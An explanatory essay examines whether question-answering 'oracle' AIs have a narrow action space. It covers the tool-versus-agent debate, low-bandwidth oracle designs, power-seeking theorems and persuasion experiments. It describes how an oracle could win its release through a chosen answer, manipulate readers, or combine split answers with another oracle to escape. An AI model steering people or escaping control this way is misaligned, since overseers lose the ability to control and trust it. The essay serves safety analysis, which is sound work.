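# Is a question-answering AI's text output a narrow action space?

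## What a question-answering AI is, and the argument that it cannot seek power

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only outputs are answers to questions. An answer can be text, a number or a choice from a list. The system has no robot arm, bank account or way of running programs on other computers. According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of this debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, and people regularly propose the design as a way to make a superintelligent system safe.

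The usual argument for the proposal is that an AI that escaped human control would have to gain some sort of power, and a system that can only produce text seems to have no way of gaining any. Whether this argument works depends on what its terms mean.

### Agents, actions and power

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for the outcomes it expects from them. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, describes an agent more fully as a system that searches over plans, chooses between them by some criteria and carries out its choice. He calls these criteria "motivations". That word, like "motive" below, refers only to the criteria and doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

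A system's action space is the set of outputs it can choose from. A thermostat's contains only on and off, while a question-answering AI's contains every answer it could give. A system's reach is the range of outcomes in the world that those outputs can lead to. The size of the action space doesn't determine the reach. Someone with two buttons has a small action space, but their reach could be large, depending on what the buttons are wired to. Someone in an empty desert could shout any sentence and still have hardly any reach.

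In this debate, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Sources of power include money, computing resources, influence over people and the ability to prevent others from switching you off. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that such things are useful for most goals, so many different agents would have reason to seek them. For example, ten million dollars could help both a person trying to cure malaria and a person trying to build casinos. Researchers have proved theorems about when something similar holds in simple mathematical models of choice.

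An AI that has some use for power may still not seek it, because what it does depends on all its options and all its criteria together. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with roughly even odds of getting away with it. She has some reason to steal the money because it would be useful, but she may still decide not to because she likes her job, objects to stealing or fears prison.

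The last term is steering, which means choosing an answer because of what it will cause and not because it is accurate.

### What it means to train a system to predict

Most of today's question-answering systems begin as predictors of text. Developers take a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, and show it the beginning of a passage. The network assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which may be a fragment of a word). The developers' software then compares those probabilities with the word that did come next. The measure of the mismatch is the loss. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next word, averaged over a text of N words:

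loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(wordₜ | the words before it)

If a network gives the true word a probability of 0.9, its loss on that word is about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this across an enormous body of writing. Developers can train a forecaster the same way on records of past events.

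In this kind of training, the data already exist, so the network's outputs cannot change the passages it is trained on next. The loss measures only how well the outputs match the data, and many different computations inside the network could produce an equally good match. Developers of chat assistants then add rounds of training in which people or other programs rate whole answers, so the score in those rounds does depend on how a reader reacts.

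### The oracle and the tool

The proposal is older than these language models. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasted oracles with "genies", which try to grant their owners' wishes, and with sovereign AIs, which act on goals of their own. Oracles looked more benign than either. Owners might misuse them and some answers might be dangerous to know, but the oracle itself seemed to pose no risk, though the paper went on to question this. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the subject at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, which means that answering is itself an action. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

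In the same year, Holden Karnofsky (2012) made a different case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes the action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person to read.

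Karnofsky insisted that his tool was not an oracle, because he took oracles to be agents with their own drives, confined to a box. But his tool only gives answers, so it is an oracle in the broad sense. He also claimed that although the system might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, it would have no reason to trick anybody, because no step in its program is to maximise anything through what it displays. He thought people should assume by default that very general AI would work this way.

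Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). His main complaint was that "show the user a plan" is an English phrase, and that the danger appears once someone tries to specify what the program computes. A raw printout is often useless. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a search tree with billions of branches, and there may be no human who can check an explanation of why a DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer. So the system has to select an explanation, and to do that well it must model the reader and predict what each candidate would lead the reader to believe. It is then choosing outputs by their effect on a person, which a tool was supposed to avoid.

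Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a forum commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Other selection criteria cause other problems. If the system selects for good results as it defines them, a false answer may score better than a true one whenever the falsehood leads the reader to the right act. If it selects for the reader's happiness, it has a reason to recommend drugs.

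This reply works well against a system that chooses among explanations by their predicted results. It has much less force against a program that prints its scores in a fixed format, as a route planner does, and Karnofsky could fairly say that he meant that kind of program. The difficulty for him is how many questions a fixed format can handle. *Tools versus agents*, another response to his post, gives the example of a tool that is asked how to prevent human suffering and returns two plans, one of which is to kill all humans. Nobody would choose that plan by accident, but the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, passes on Armstrong's worry that a summary may leave out a drawback that people would have cared about, or present the plan as attractively as possible.

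### The argument in numbered premises

The argument that an oracle cannot seek power does not need Karnofsky's claim about the inside of the system. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The system can only emit text.
2. Text by itself acquires nothing and resists nothing, so none of the system's options would gain it power.
3. A system with no power-gaining options has no use for a plan to gain power.
4. Therefore the system will not seek power.

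Premise 1 is true of an oracle by definition. Premise 3 is reasonable for anything that chooses sensibly, although a badly trained system might pursue plans that cannot work. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and especially on the words "by itself". Text that nobody reads acquires nothing, but people build oracles to read their answers and act on them, and an answer with a reader is no longer text by itself. As Gwern remarks of route planners, there is little point in getting directions if you don't then drive. The second half of premise 2 follows from the first only if nobody acts on the text, in which case the oracle would be useless.

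The argument also conflates two claims. The capacity claim is that no answer the system could give would lead to it gaining power. The motive claim is that the system does not choose its answers for their effects. The numbered argument derives the motive claim from the capacity claim through premise 3, so if the capacity claim fails, the argument provides no evidence about motive.

Either claim can hold without the other. Gwern points out that Google Maps and Waze change traffic across whole cities because countless drivers follow their answers, and that sending each driver down the individually best road can leave everyone slower. These programs have considerable reach, but Karnofsky does not describe them as trying to steer outcomes. Conversely, a system that would choose any answer that gained it influence has the motive to seek power, but it lacks the options if it can only say "yes"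 or "no" to a question where neither reply changes anything that matters.

In a small model from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), both claims fail at once. The oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. The ordinary outputs end the episode, while e is an answer that eventually leads people to release the system, which brings the highest reward available. A system that maximises reward will therefore pick e. This result depends on e being on the list and on release being rewarded, so removing either condition blocks it. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a design for removing each: one restricts the list to answers that people have judged safe, and the other sets the reward so that escape brings none.

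Armstrong and O'Rourke make both assumptions pessimistic because a design that is safe in the worst case should be safe in milder ones. They also say that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers. So their model is not evidence that a real oracle would have such an output available, or that training would reward it for using one.

Carlsmith makes a similar distinction for AI systems in general, between "option control", which shapes what a system is able to do, and "motivation control", which shapes the criteria it uses to choose. He thinks people use a mixture of both on each other. For example, we make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong. An oracle for which both kinds of control were somewhat imperfect might still be safe enough in practice if the few power-gaining answers it could give were unlikely to work and its reasons for giving them were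 weak.

### Who holds which claim

The unrestricted capacity claim tends to appear in the writing of its critics, who present it as the natural first thought and then reject it. Armstrong and O'Rourke reject it for AIs that answer in free text. They write that even if the box is perfect and answers are the only way out, "the AI can affect the world through its answers", whether by persuasion, bribery or advice with delayed effects. Experiments now provide some evidence about persuasion by AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke do defend a restricted version of the claim, that a bare yes or no is very unlikely to let an AI escape.

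The motive claim has had more committed defenders. Karnofsky considers it a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes a related position on different grounds, proposing a question-answering "Scientist AI" whose training objective does not depend on its interactions with the world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke, however, expect most oracles to have reason to manipulate their users. Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* Gwern summarises, suggested that a system built to give correct answers could use power to score better, either by getting people to ask easier questions or by making the world simpler and so easier to answer questions about.

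Carlsmith is more guarded. He lists conditions that a system must meet before the worrying kind of power-seeking makes sense for it. Its behaviour must come from planning that considers ways to gain power. Some of its criteria must concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to get power and use it. He notes that a language model might be able to plan even if planning does not drive its output. He also thinks that some of these conditions could arise in a network trained only to predict the next token, even if nobody intended it.

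Karnofsky's argument applies only to programs in which the programmers can separate the step that scores the options from the step that acts on them, a condition that matters more now than it did in 2012. He thought, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves such separable steps, and he allowed that a "black box" copy of a human mind might not permit a tool mode. A large neural network is closer to the black box than to Google Maps, because its developers set the loss and the data but do not write the steps. They can still choose to connect it only to a screen, but they can't confirm from the code that no part of the network selects answers for the effects those answers would have.

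### Why the question is live in 2026

In a 2023 discussion of *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a post that looked back at Karnofsky's forecast, one commenter judged both camps "fairly wrong" because single systems had become far more general than the tool camp expected, yet were extremely non-agentic. The second point is now out of date. Many of the assistants that companies now sell can also search the web, run code and operate other software, so premise 1 is false for them.

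Gwern had predicted pressure in this direction, partly because of speed. If a human check takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed, and competitors who drop the check will pull ahead. He also argued that systems free to choose their own data and experiments would learn better than systems that only answer questions.

Answer-only systems are still in use, though. People ask language models to forecast elections, prices and wars, and the models return only a probability with some reasoning attached. Researchers also still propose the design for safety. Bengio and colleagues want a non-agentic system to serve, among other things, as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. The system's output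 would be a single number, which is about as narrow as an action space gets, but that number would determine whether each action the agent proposes goes ahead.

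## How to measure the width of a text channel

A guardrail that reports only a probability can count as a narrow or a wide channel, depending on how you measure it. You could count the possible outputs, work out which outcomes they can lead to, or observe how much people change their behaviour when the outputs change.

### Counting the outputs

The easiest way to measure a text channel's width is to count the different texts it can carry. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 100,000^500, or 10^2500, different answers of 500 tokens (a bit less than a page of English). Ten yes/no answers, by comparison, have 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns. Large counts are easier to compare in bits. One bit is the information in a single yes/no answer, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

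| Answer format | Possible outputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| A probability in whole percentages | 101 | about 6.7 |
| Ten yes/no answers | 1,024 | 10 |
| 500 tokens of free text | 10^2500 | about 8,300 |

By this measure, a system that can only produce text has an enormous action space. A robot arm with six joints, each of which can take 1,000 positions, has only 10^18 poses, although its options also multiply if you count sequences of poses. Nearly all of the 10^2500 possible 500-token sequences are gibberish, and many of the rest are paraphrases of each other. But even if only one in 10^2000 made sense and added something new, 10^500 would remain.

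Counting the possible outputs does not measure their effects. A program that writes 500-token answers to a file nobody opens has 10^2500 possible outputs but affects no one.

### When one output is enough

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, a reward-maximising oracle picks e, the one output that leads to its release, regardless of the number n of ordinary outputs. It picks e whether the list has two outputs or 10^2500.

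The length of the list still matters indirectly, because a longer list is more likely to contain a bad entry. Suppose each possible output independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being one that leads to release. The chance that a list of n outputs contains at least one such output is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about two in a million for a yes/no answer, about 0.1% for 1,024 outputs, and above 99.99% for ten million. Real answers are not independent draws and nobody knows the true rate, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

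Whether a list of possible outputs is harmless or dangerous also depends on how the system chooses from it. A system that picked outputs at random would hit a single bad entry with probability 1/(n + 1), so a longer list would make it safer. A longer list gives no such protection when the system searches for the output with the highest reward.

Reach also depends on the readers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes friends ordering pizza together who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza and needs only one sentence to use it. Tarsney treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, which is close to what reach means here. The program that writes to the unopened file can bring about only one distribution, the one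 that would have occurred anyway.

A single number can also have large effects when it informs a high-stakes decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses clinical models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which may then cause the patient's death.

### Measuring influence on a population

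Reach is hard to measure directly, because it covers everything a system's outputs could lead to. It is easier to measure how much people's behaviour changes when a system's outputs change. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this kind for digital platforms. They wanted something that antitrust investigators could use without first having to settle which market a company competes in. Performative power is the largest average change that a firm could cause in a group of people by changing its algorithm:

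P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the group of people and |U| is their number. For each person u, z(u) is a record of what they do now, such as how many hours they spend watching a certain type of video, and z_f(u) is what the record would become if the firm took action f. dist gives the distance between the two records, and E averages over chance. The supremum, or "sup", is the largest average effect of any action in F. If some action would make half of the users watch two more hours and leave the rest unaffected, its average effect is one hour, so P is at least one hour.

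The definition also fits systems that, much like an oracle, only publish predictions. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, applies it to traffic forecasts, where it measures how far a platform could shift traffic by changing the forecasts it publishes.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied the definition in a field experiment on online search. They started from the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page on the user's own computer. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random. More than 80 people used it in their everyday browsing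 for five months and made about 57,000 queries.

On Google, moving the top result down by one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down by two places cut them by more than 50%. When the researchers combined the demotion with adverts or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks, averaged over the queries where Google naturally shows such elements. The effect on Bing was larger, but the estimate was less precise because participants made few Bing searches.

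These percentages are relative to the clicks that the top result normally gets, whereas performative power here is the absolute change in the probability of a click. If half of all searches ended in a click on the top result, a 42% cut would be a change of 21 percentage points. The study had few participants, and clicking on a link is a low-stakes choice, so the percentages may not be similar for a chatbot's medical advice.

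Still, the experiment illustrates that the number of possible outputs is a poor measure of their effect. A search engine answers a question with an ordered list of links, and ten links have about 3.6 million possible orders. The experiment only swapped the top two links, which is a choice between two outputs, or one bit, yet the swap redirected a large share of the top link's visitors.

Using performative power to show that an oracle is safe has two problems. First, P is the largest effect among all available actions, so an experiment on any one action gives only a lower bound. That suits an antitrust investigator who wants to show that a company has at least a certain amount of influence, but a developer who wants to show that an oracle has little influence needs an upper bound, and testing a few thousand answers out of 10^2500 can't provide one. Second, P averages each action's effect over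 users. If an answer persuades one engineer out of a million users to release the system, and dist counts that as a change of 1, the average effect is only one in a million. Performative power would therefore give almost no weight to the output e, which matters most in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model.

The measure is better suited to broad and gradual influence. Hardt and colleagues studied it in a simplified market where people adapt to get a favourable decision from a firm's classifier. A monopoly has the most performative power if it can tailor its decisions to each individual. The firm loses power as people's alternatives improve, because they will adapt only if the firm's advantage over those alternatives is worth the effort. In one version, two competing firms offer perfect substitutes and neither has any power. However, if many firms collude, together they have as much power as a monopoly.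 A chatbot that adapts its answers to each reader looks more like the personalising monopoly, at least for people who consult nothing else. Competition between chatbots might reduce this power, but presumably by less if they all ran on the same model.

Hardt and colleagues also connect performative power to the incentive to steer. They compare two predictive models. A firm gets the first by ordinary training on past data. The other is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the best expected score once its own effect on people counts. They prove that

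loss of the ordinary model ≤ loss of the performatively optimal model + 4·L·P

where both losses include the model's effect on people, and L is a limit on how fast the loss can change as people's data change. So the most that a predictor could gain in accuracy by steering is 4LP. If P is zero, steering gains it nothing. If P is large, there may be a lot to gain, but the formula doesn't guarantee it, because it only sets a ceiling. It also doesn't imply that a system trained in the ordinary way would look for the gain.

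### What the power-seeking theorems count

The more general theorems about power-seeking link options to power in a way that seems, at first glance, to count against any system with a wide output channel. The best known are in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (Turner et al., 2021). The philosopher David Thorstad sets out a simplified version of them in order to criticise it, and makes his case most fully in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

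In Turner's model, the world has a finite number of states. In each state an agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, and it collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state s is roughly how well an agent could expect to do from there, if you don't know in advance which states it will find rewarding:

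Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward the agent would collect from s if it acted optimally. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and the formula subtracts it because power should concern only the future. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power, for "most" reward functions. To define "most", they take a way of assigning rewards to states, swap the rewards around in every possible way, and count how often each state has more power than the other. Suppose that an agent can either shut down, which puts it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. In four of them, the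 reward of 3 is in the room, so a patient agent enters the room. If the room had 100 states and all the rewards were different, it would contain the best state in 100 out of every 101 assignments.

A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. Turner and his colleagues concluded that optimal agents would generally avoid shutdown, and conjectured that such agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In a 2022 follow-up paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli studied "parametrically retargetable" decision-makers, roughly systems whose choices you can redirect by changing a parameter.

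In these theorems, an option is a future, or strictly, a pattern of visits to states. Two actions that lead to the same future add only one option between them, so the 10^2500 possible texts do not count as options in themselves. If nobody reads an oracle's answers, it has one future, however large its vocabulary. An oracle with only two buttons could have many futures if one of the buttons leads to its release.

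### What the critics object to

Thorstad's most relevant objection is about the shuffling. He imagines developers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then there is an easy way to make agents harmless. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same and value them similarly. But then counting states doesn't tell us what agents will prefer, and the original argument about shutdown relied on counting them.

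You could multiply an oracle's outputs by adding a million paraphrases of each answer, but nobody would think this made it more dangerous. Before we can use a count of options to predict anything, we have to decide which options differ in ways that matter to the system.

Thorstad also objects that shuffled rewards don't tell you how an actual agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of shufflings that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. The earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a related complaint about "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing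 about the people who build the system, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make.

This second complaint is particularly strong for oracles. A developer who scores an oracle on the accuracy of its last answer gives the same score to all futures in which that answer was equally accurate, however much freedom the oracle has in them. Rewards are therefore not assigned at random among possible futures. The theorems would become relevant again if influence helped the oracle to be accurate, or if training produced a system with criteria other than the score. Both are possible, but counting the oracle's options doesn't establish either.

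I find other parts of Thorstad's case weaker, one might say if one were grading it; the weakest is his evidence about goals.

He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognise a bad plan, but much weaker evidence about what criteria a more capable system would use to choose its plans.

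Tarsney tries to defend a version of instrumental convergence that assumes less than Turner's. Instead of assuming discounted rewards, he considers any agent that maximises the expected value of some ranking of final outcomes. If one situation lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over final outcomes that another does, and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Having more money might be an approximate example.

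But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all of them and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. In a four-outcome version of his example, neither of two options is simply more powerful. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers A, because A guarantees it a satisfactory result and B gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success, compared with 1/3 under A.

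So no single number for the width of an oracle's channel could predict in general which options the system would want. Tarsney thinks prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power helps with almost any goal. He expects instrumental convergence to be relatively uninformative in a world where many parties hold each other in check. He also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

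Wide reach gives an oracle the opportunity to seek power, but not necessarily a motive. These theorems all assume an agent that already ranks outcomes in the world, so they don't apply to an oracle without such a ranking, even if millions of people act on its answers. An oracle that does rank outcomes could favor an answer that led to its release, for the reasons Turner and Tarsney give.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

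A low-bandwidth oracle limits an AI's opportunity to do harm by letting it choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe beforehand. The extreme case is a single question with a yes/no answer. For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permitting only shorter messages.

No one has a reliable way to estimate K, partly because of length and partly because the meaning of even a short answer depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless in reply to "Will it rain tomorrow?" but could be the output the designers wanted to exclude in reply to "Is it safe to connect you to the internet?" So people would have to check each list along with its question and what they plan to do after each answer.

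The reward must also cover only one question. The oracle gives its answer, people wait to see what happens, the oracle receives its reward, and the episode ends. If the reward depended on a series of questions, the oracle could have reason to give answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

In their main example, L is a list of companies and the question is which company's stock will do best over the next week. The reward for naming company o is

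R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't define r(o), but it is presumably the company's rank at the end of the week, with 1 for the best performer. With eleven companies, naming the best one earns (11 − 1)/10 = 1, naming the second best earns 0.9, and naming the worst earns 0. The oracle never writes a sentence about the stock market. It only points at an entry on a list.

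The same approach can handle questions whose answers are hard to check. Suppose a funder wants to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. If it funds only the oracle's pick, it has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose that it also fund another project chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better the oracle's pick turns out. The funder's judgement of "better" can be subjective, provided the oracle can predict it.

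There is a complication, because people read these answers and act on them. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, its answer can become true because it gave it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". Let ∅ be a blank answer, which means that the oracle stays silent. A question has this property if

arg max E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = arg max E[R(o′)]

where both sides look for the answer o′ in L with the highest expected reward. In words, the answer that would have been best if the oracle had stayed silent is still the best one when it speaks.

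Suppose that company A would gain 10% over the week and company B 4% if the oracle named neither, and that being named adds 3 percentage points to a company's gain. A then wins whichever company the oracle names, by 13% to 4% if it names A and by 10% to 7% if it names B. Now suppose that being named adds 8 points instead. Naming B would lift its gain to 12%, ahead of A's 10%, so either answer would earn the full reward, and the oracle decides which company gains more. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard questions like this as the worst to ask.

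People checked L for answers that would lead to the oracle's release. A company's name is very unlikely to do that, but any name on the list could still move a stock price. Whoever draws up such a list therefore has to decide which kinds of harm to check for.

### Why safe answers can be dangerous together

Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, so L can have 2^5 = 32 entries. They want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The obvious solution is to ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

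Splitting an answer between two oracles works if people can check the first half by itself. They run the first oracle, reward it, shut it down, and then do the same with the second. But if they can't tell whether the first half was right until they have the second, both rewards depend on the combined message. Each oracle could then supply half of a message that leads to the oracles' release. The designers have judged a set L of 32 short messages to be safe, but the readers now face 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that nobody has judged. As Armstrong and O'Rourke put it, the safety of L doesn't imply the safety of L × L.

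About 8,300 yes/no answers carry as much information as 500 tokens of free text, and a popular service could give that many in a few seconds. That doesn't make a yes/no service equivalent to an essay writer, because the answers go to different people with different questions, and nobody reads them as one message. It becomes a problem if the same people combine the answers and the system has something to gain from the combination. The restriction to one question at a time is meant to remove that incentive. But whether a trained system would care about only one question depends on its motives, which the list can't guarantee.

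### What narrowness costs

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose among answers that someone has already written down. It could pick the most promising of 32 drug candidates, but it couldn't suggest a new one. Twenty bits are still enough to pick one item out of a million, so the design could be valuable where people or ordinary software can produce candidates cheaply but testing them is expensive.

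Getting those 20 bits safely takes time, though. At 5 bits per round, they require four rounds, and people have to check the result of each round before starting the next. If checking takes a week, the full answer takes about a month. If the question is which research project will succeed, each round could take years and would also mean paying for a second project. Many questions can't be divided into rounds. Half of a computer program, for example, usually doesn't run, so people can't test it until they have the other half. A choice from a list also comes without reasons, which makes it hard for people to notice when the oracle has misunderstood them.

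Developers have an incentive to widen the channel because a short explanation is more useful than a yes or no, a conversation is more useful than a single reply, and a system that can run its own experiments saves the customer the work of running them. Gwern argued that competition adds to this pressure. Tarsney notes that systems that carry out complex plans by themselves could be enormously valuable because they can replace human labour.

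This pressure doesn't apply equally everywhere. Banks readily use lending models that return only a risk estimate, an example that Fybish and Susnjak also discuss. Such a model has few outputs, but it sells because banks use them to set interest rates. Customers will accept a small number of outputs if important decisions depend on each one. Demand is much lower for an oracle with a short reach, because customers pay for answers in order to act on them. The low-bandwidth design is therefore most plausible for an organisation that has its own reasons to accept slow and limited answers, such as an AI developer that wants to question a new model before trusting it with free text.

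## How answers act through the people and machines that read them

An oracle that writes free text can affect the world through a person only if the text changes what the person believes or intends, the person acts on it, and the action makes a difference. Researchers have often measured changes in belief, less often changes in behaviour, and hardly ever the eventual outcomes.

### From text to belief

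In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025, later published in *Science*) report what they believe are the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

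On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points. Conversations with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by 11.8 points. Conversations moved opinions more than a single 200-word message from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

In these experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also directly tested how much steering adds. They trained a second model to predict how far a reply would change the reader's opinion. At every turn, their software generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open-source models and made their claims slightly less accurate. For commercial models the gain was only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies differed less. The researchers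 built in this steering, so the result doesn't show whether a system would develop it unprompted. But it does suggest that ordinary text from a model told to persuade already has most of the effect.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, software randomly matched participants with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human. The table gives the results in points on a 100-point scale.

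| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

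The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from how much text it could produce. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters, but it still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points. A limit on message length would have to be much tighter than 50 words to prevent persuasion.

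Readers were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

But most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow, which matters for systems that people consult every day.

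### From belief to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions. To sign, participants had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The study found no sign that the models best at changing opinions were also the best at getting people to act.

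But across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, how much a version changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it produced (the correlation was 0.05). Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. With so few versions, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, an answer can apparently get people to act on views they already hold, and measuring only opinions would not detect this effect.

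In the fourth experiment of the study with debaters, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI instructed to raise donations increased them by 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and detected no remaining effect from either.

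Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, got a very different result. Their participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet participants gave an average of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

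If the AI had moved donations by the same proportion as in the Save the Children experiment, the difference would have been about £20, which a study with 572 people would almost certainly have detected. The stakes and the charity were different, but so were the instructions, since the fundraising AI had a goal while ChatGPT only had to give advice. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers'. Maier and colleagues attribute the change to the model accommodating each user's point of view.

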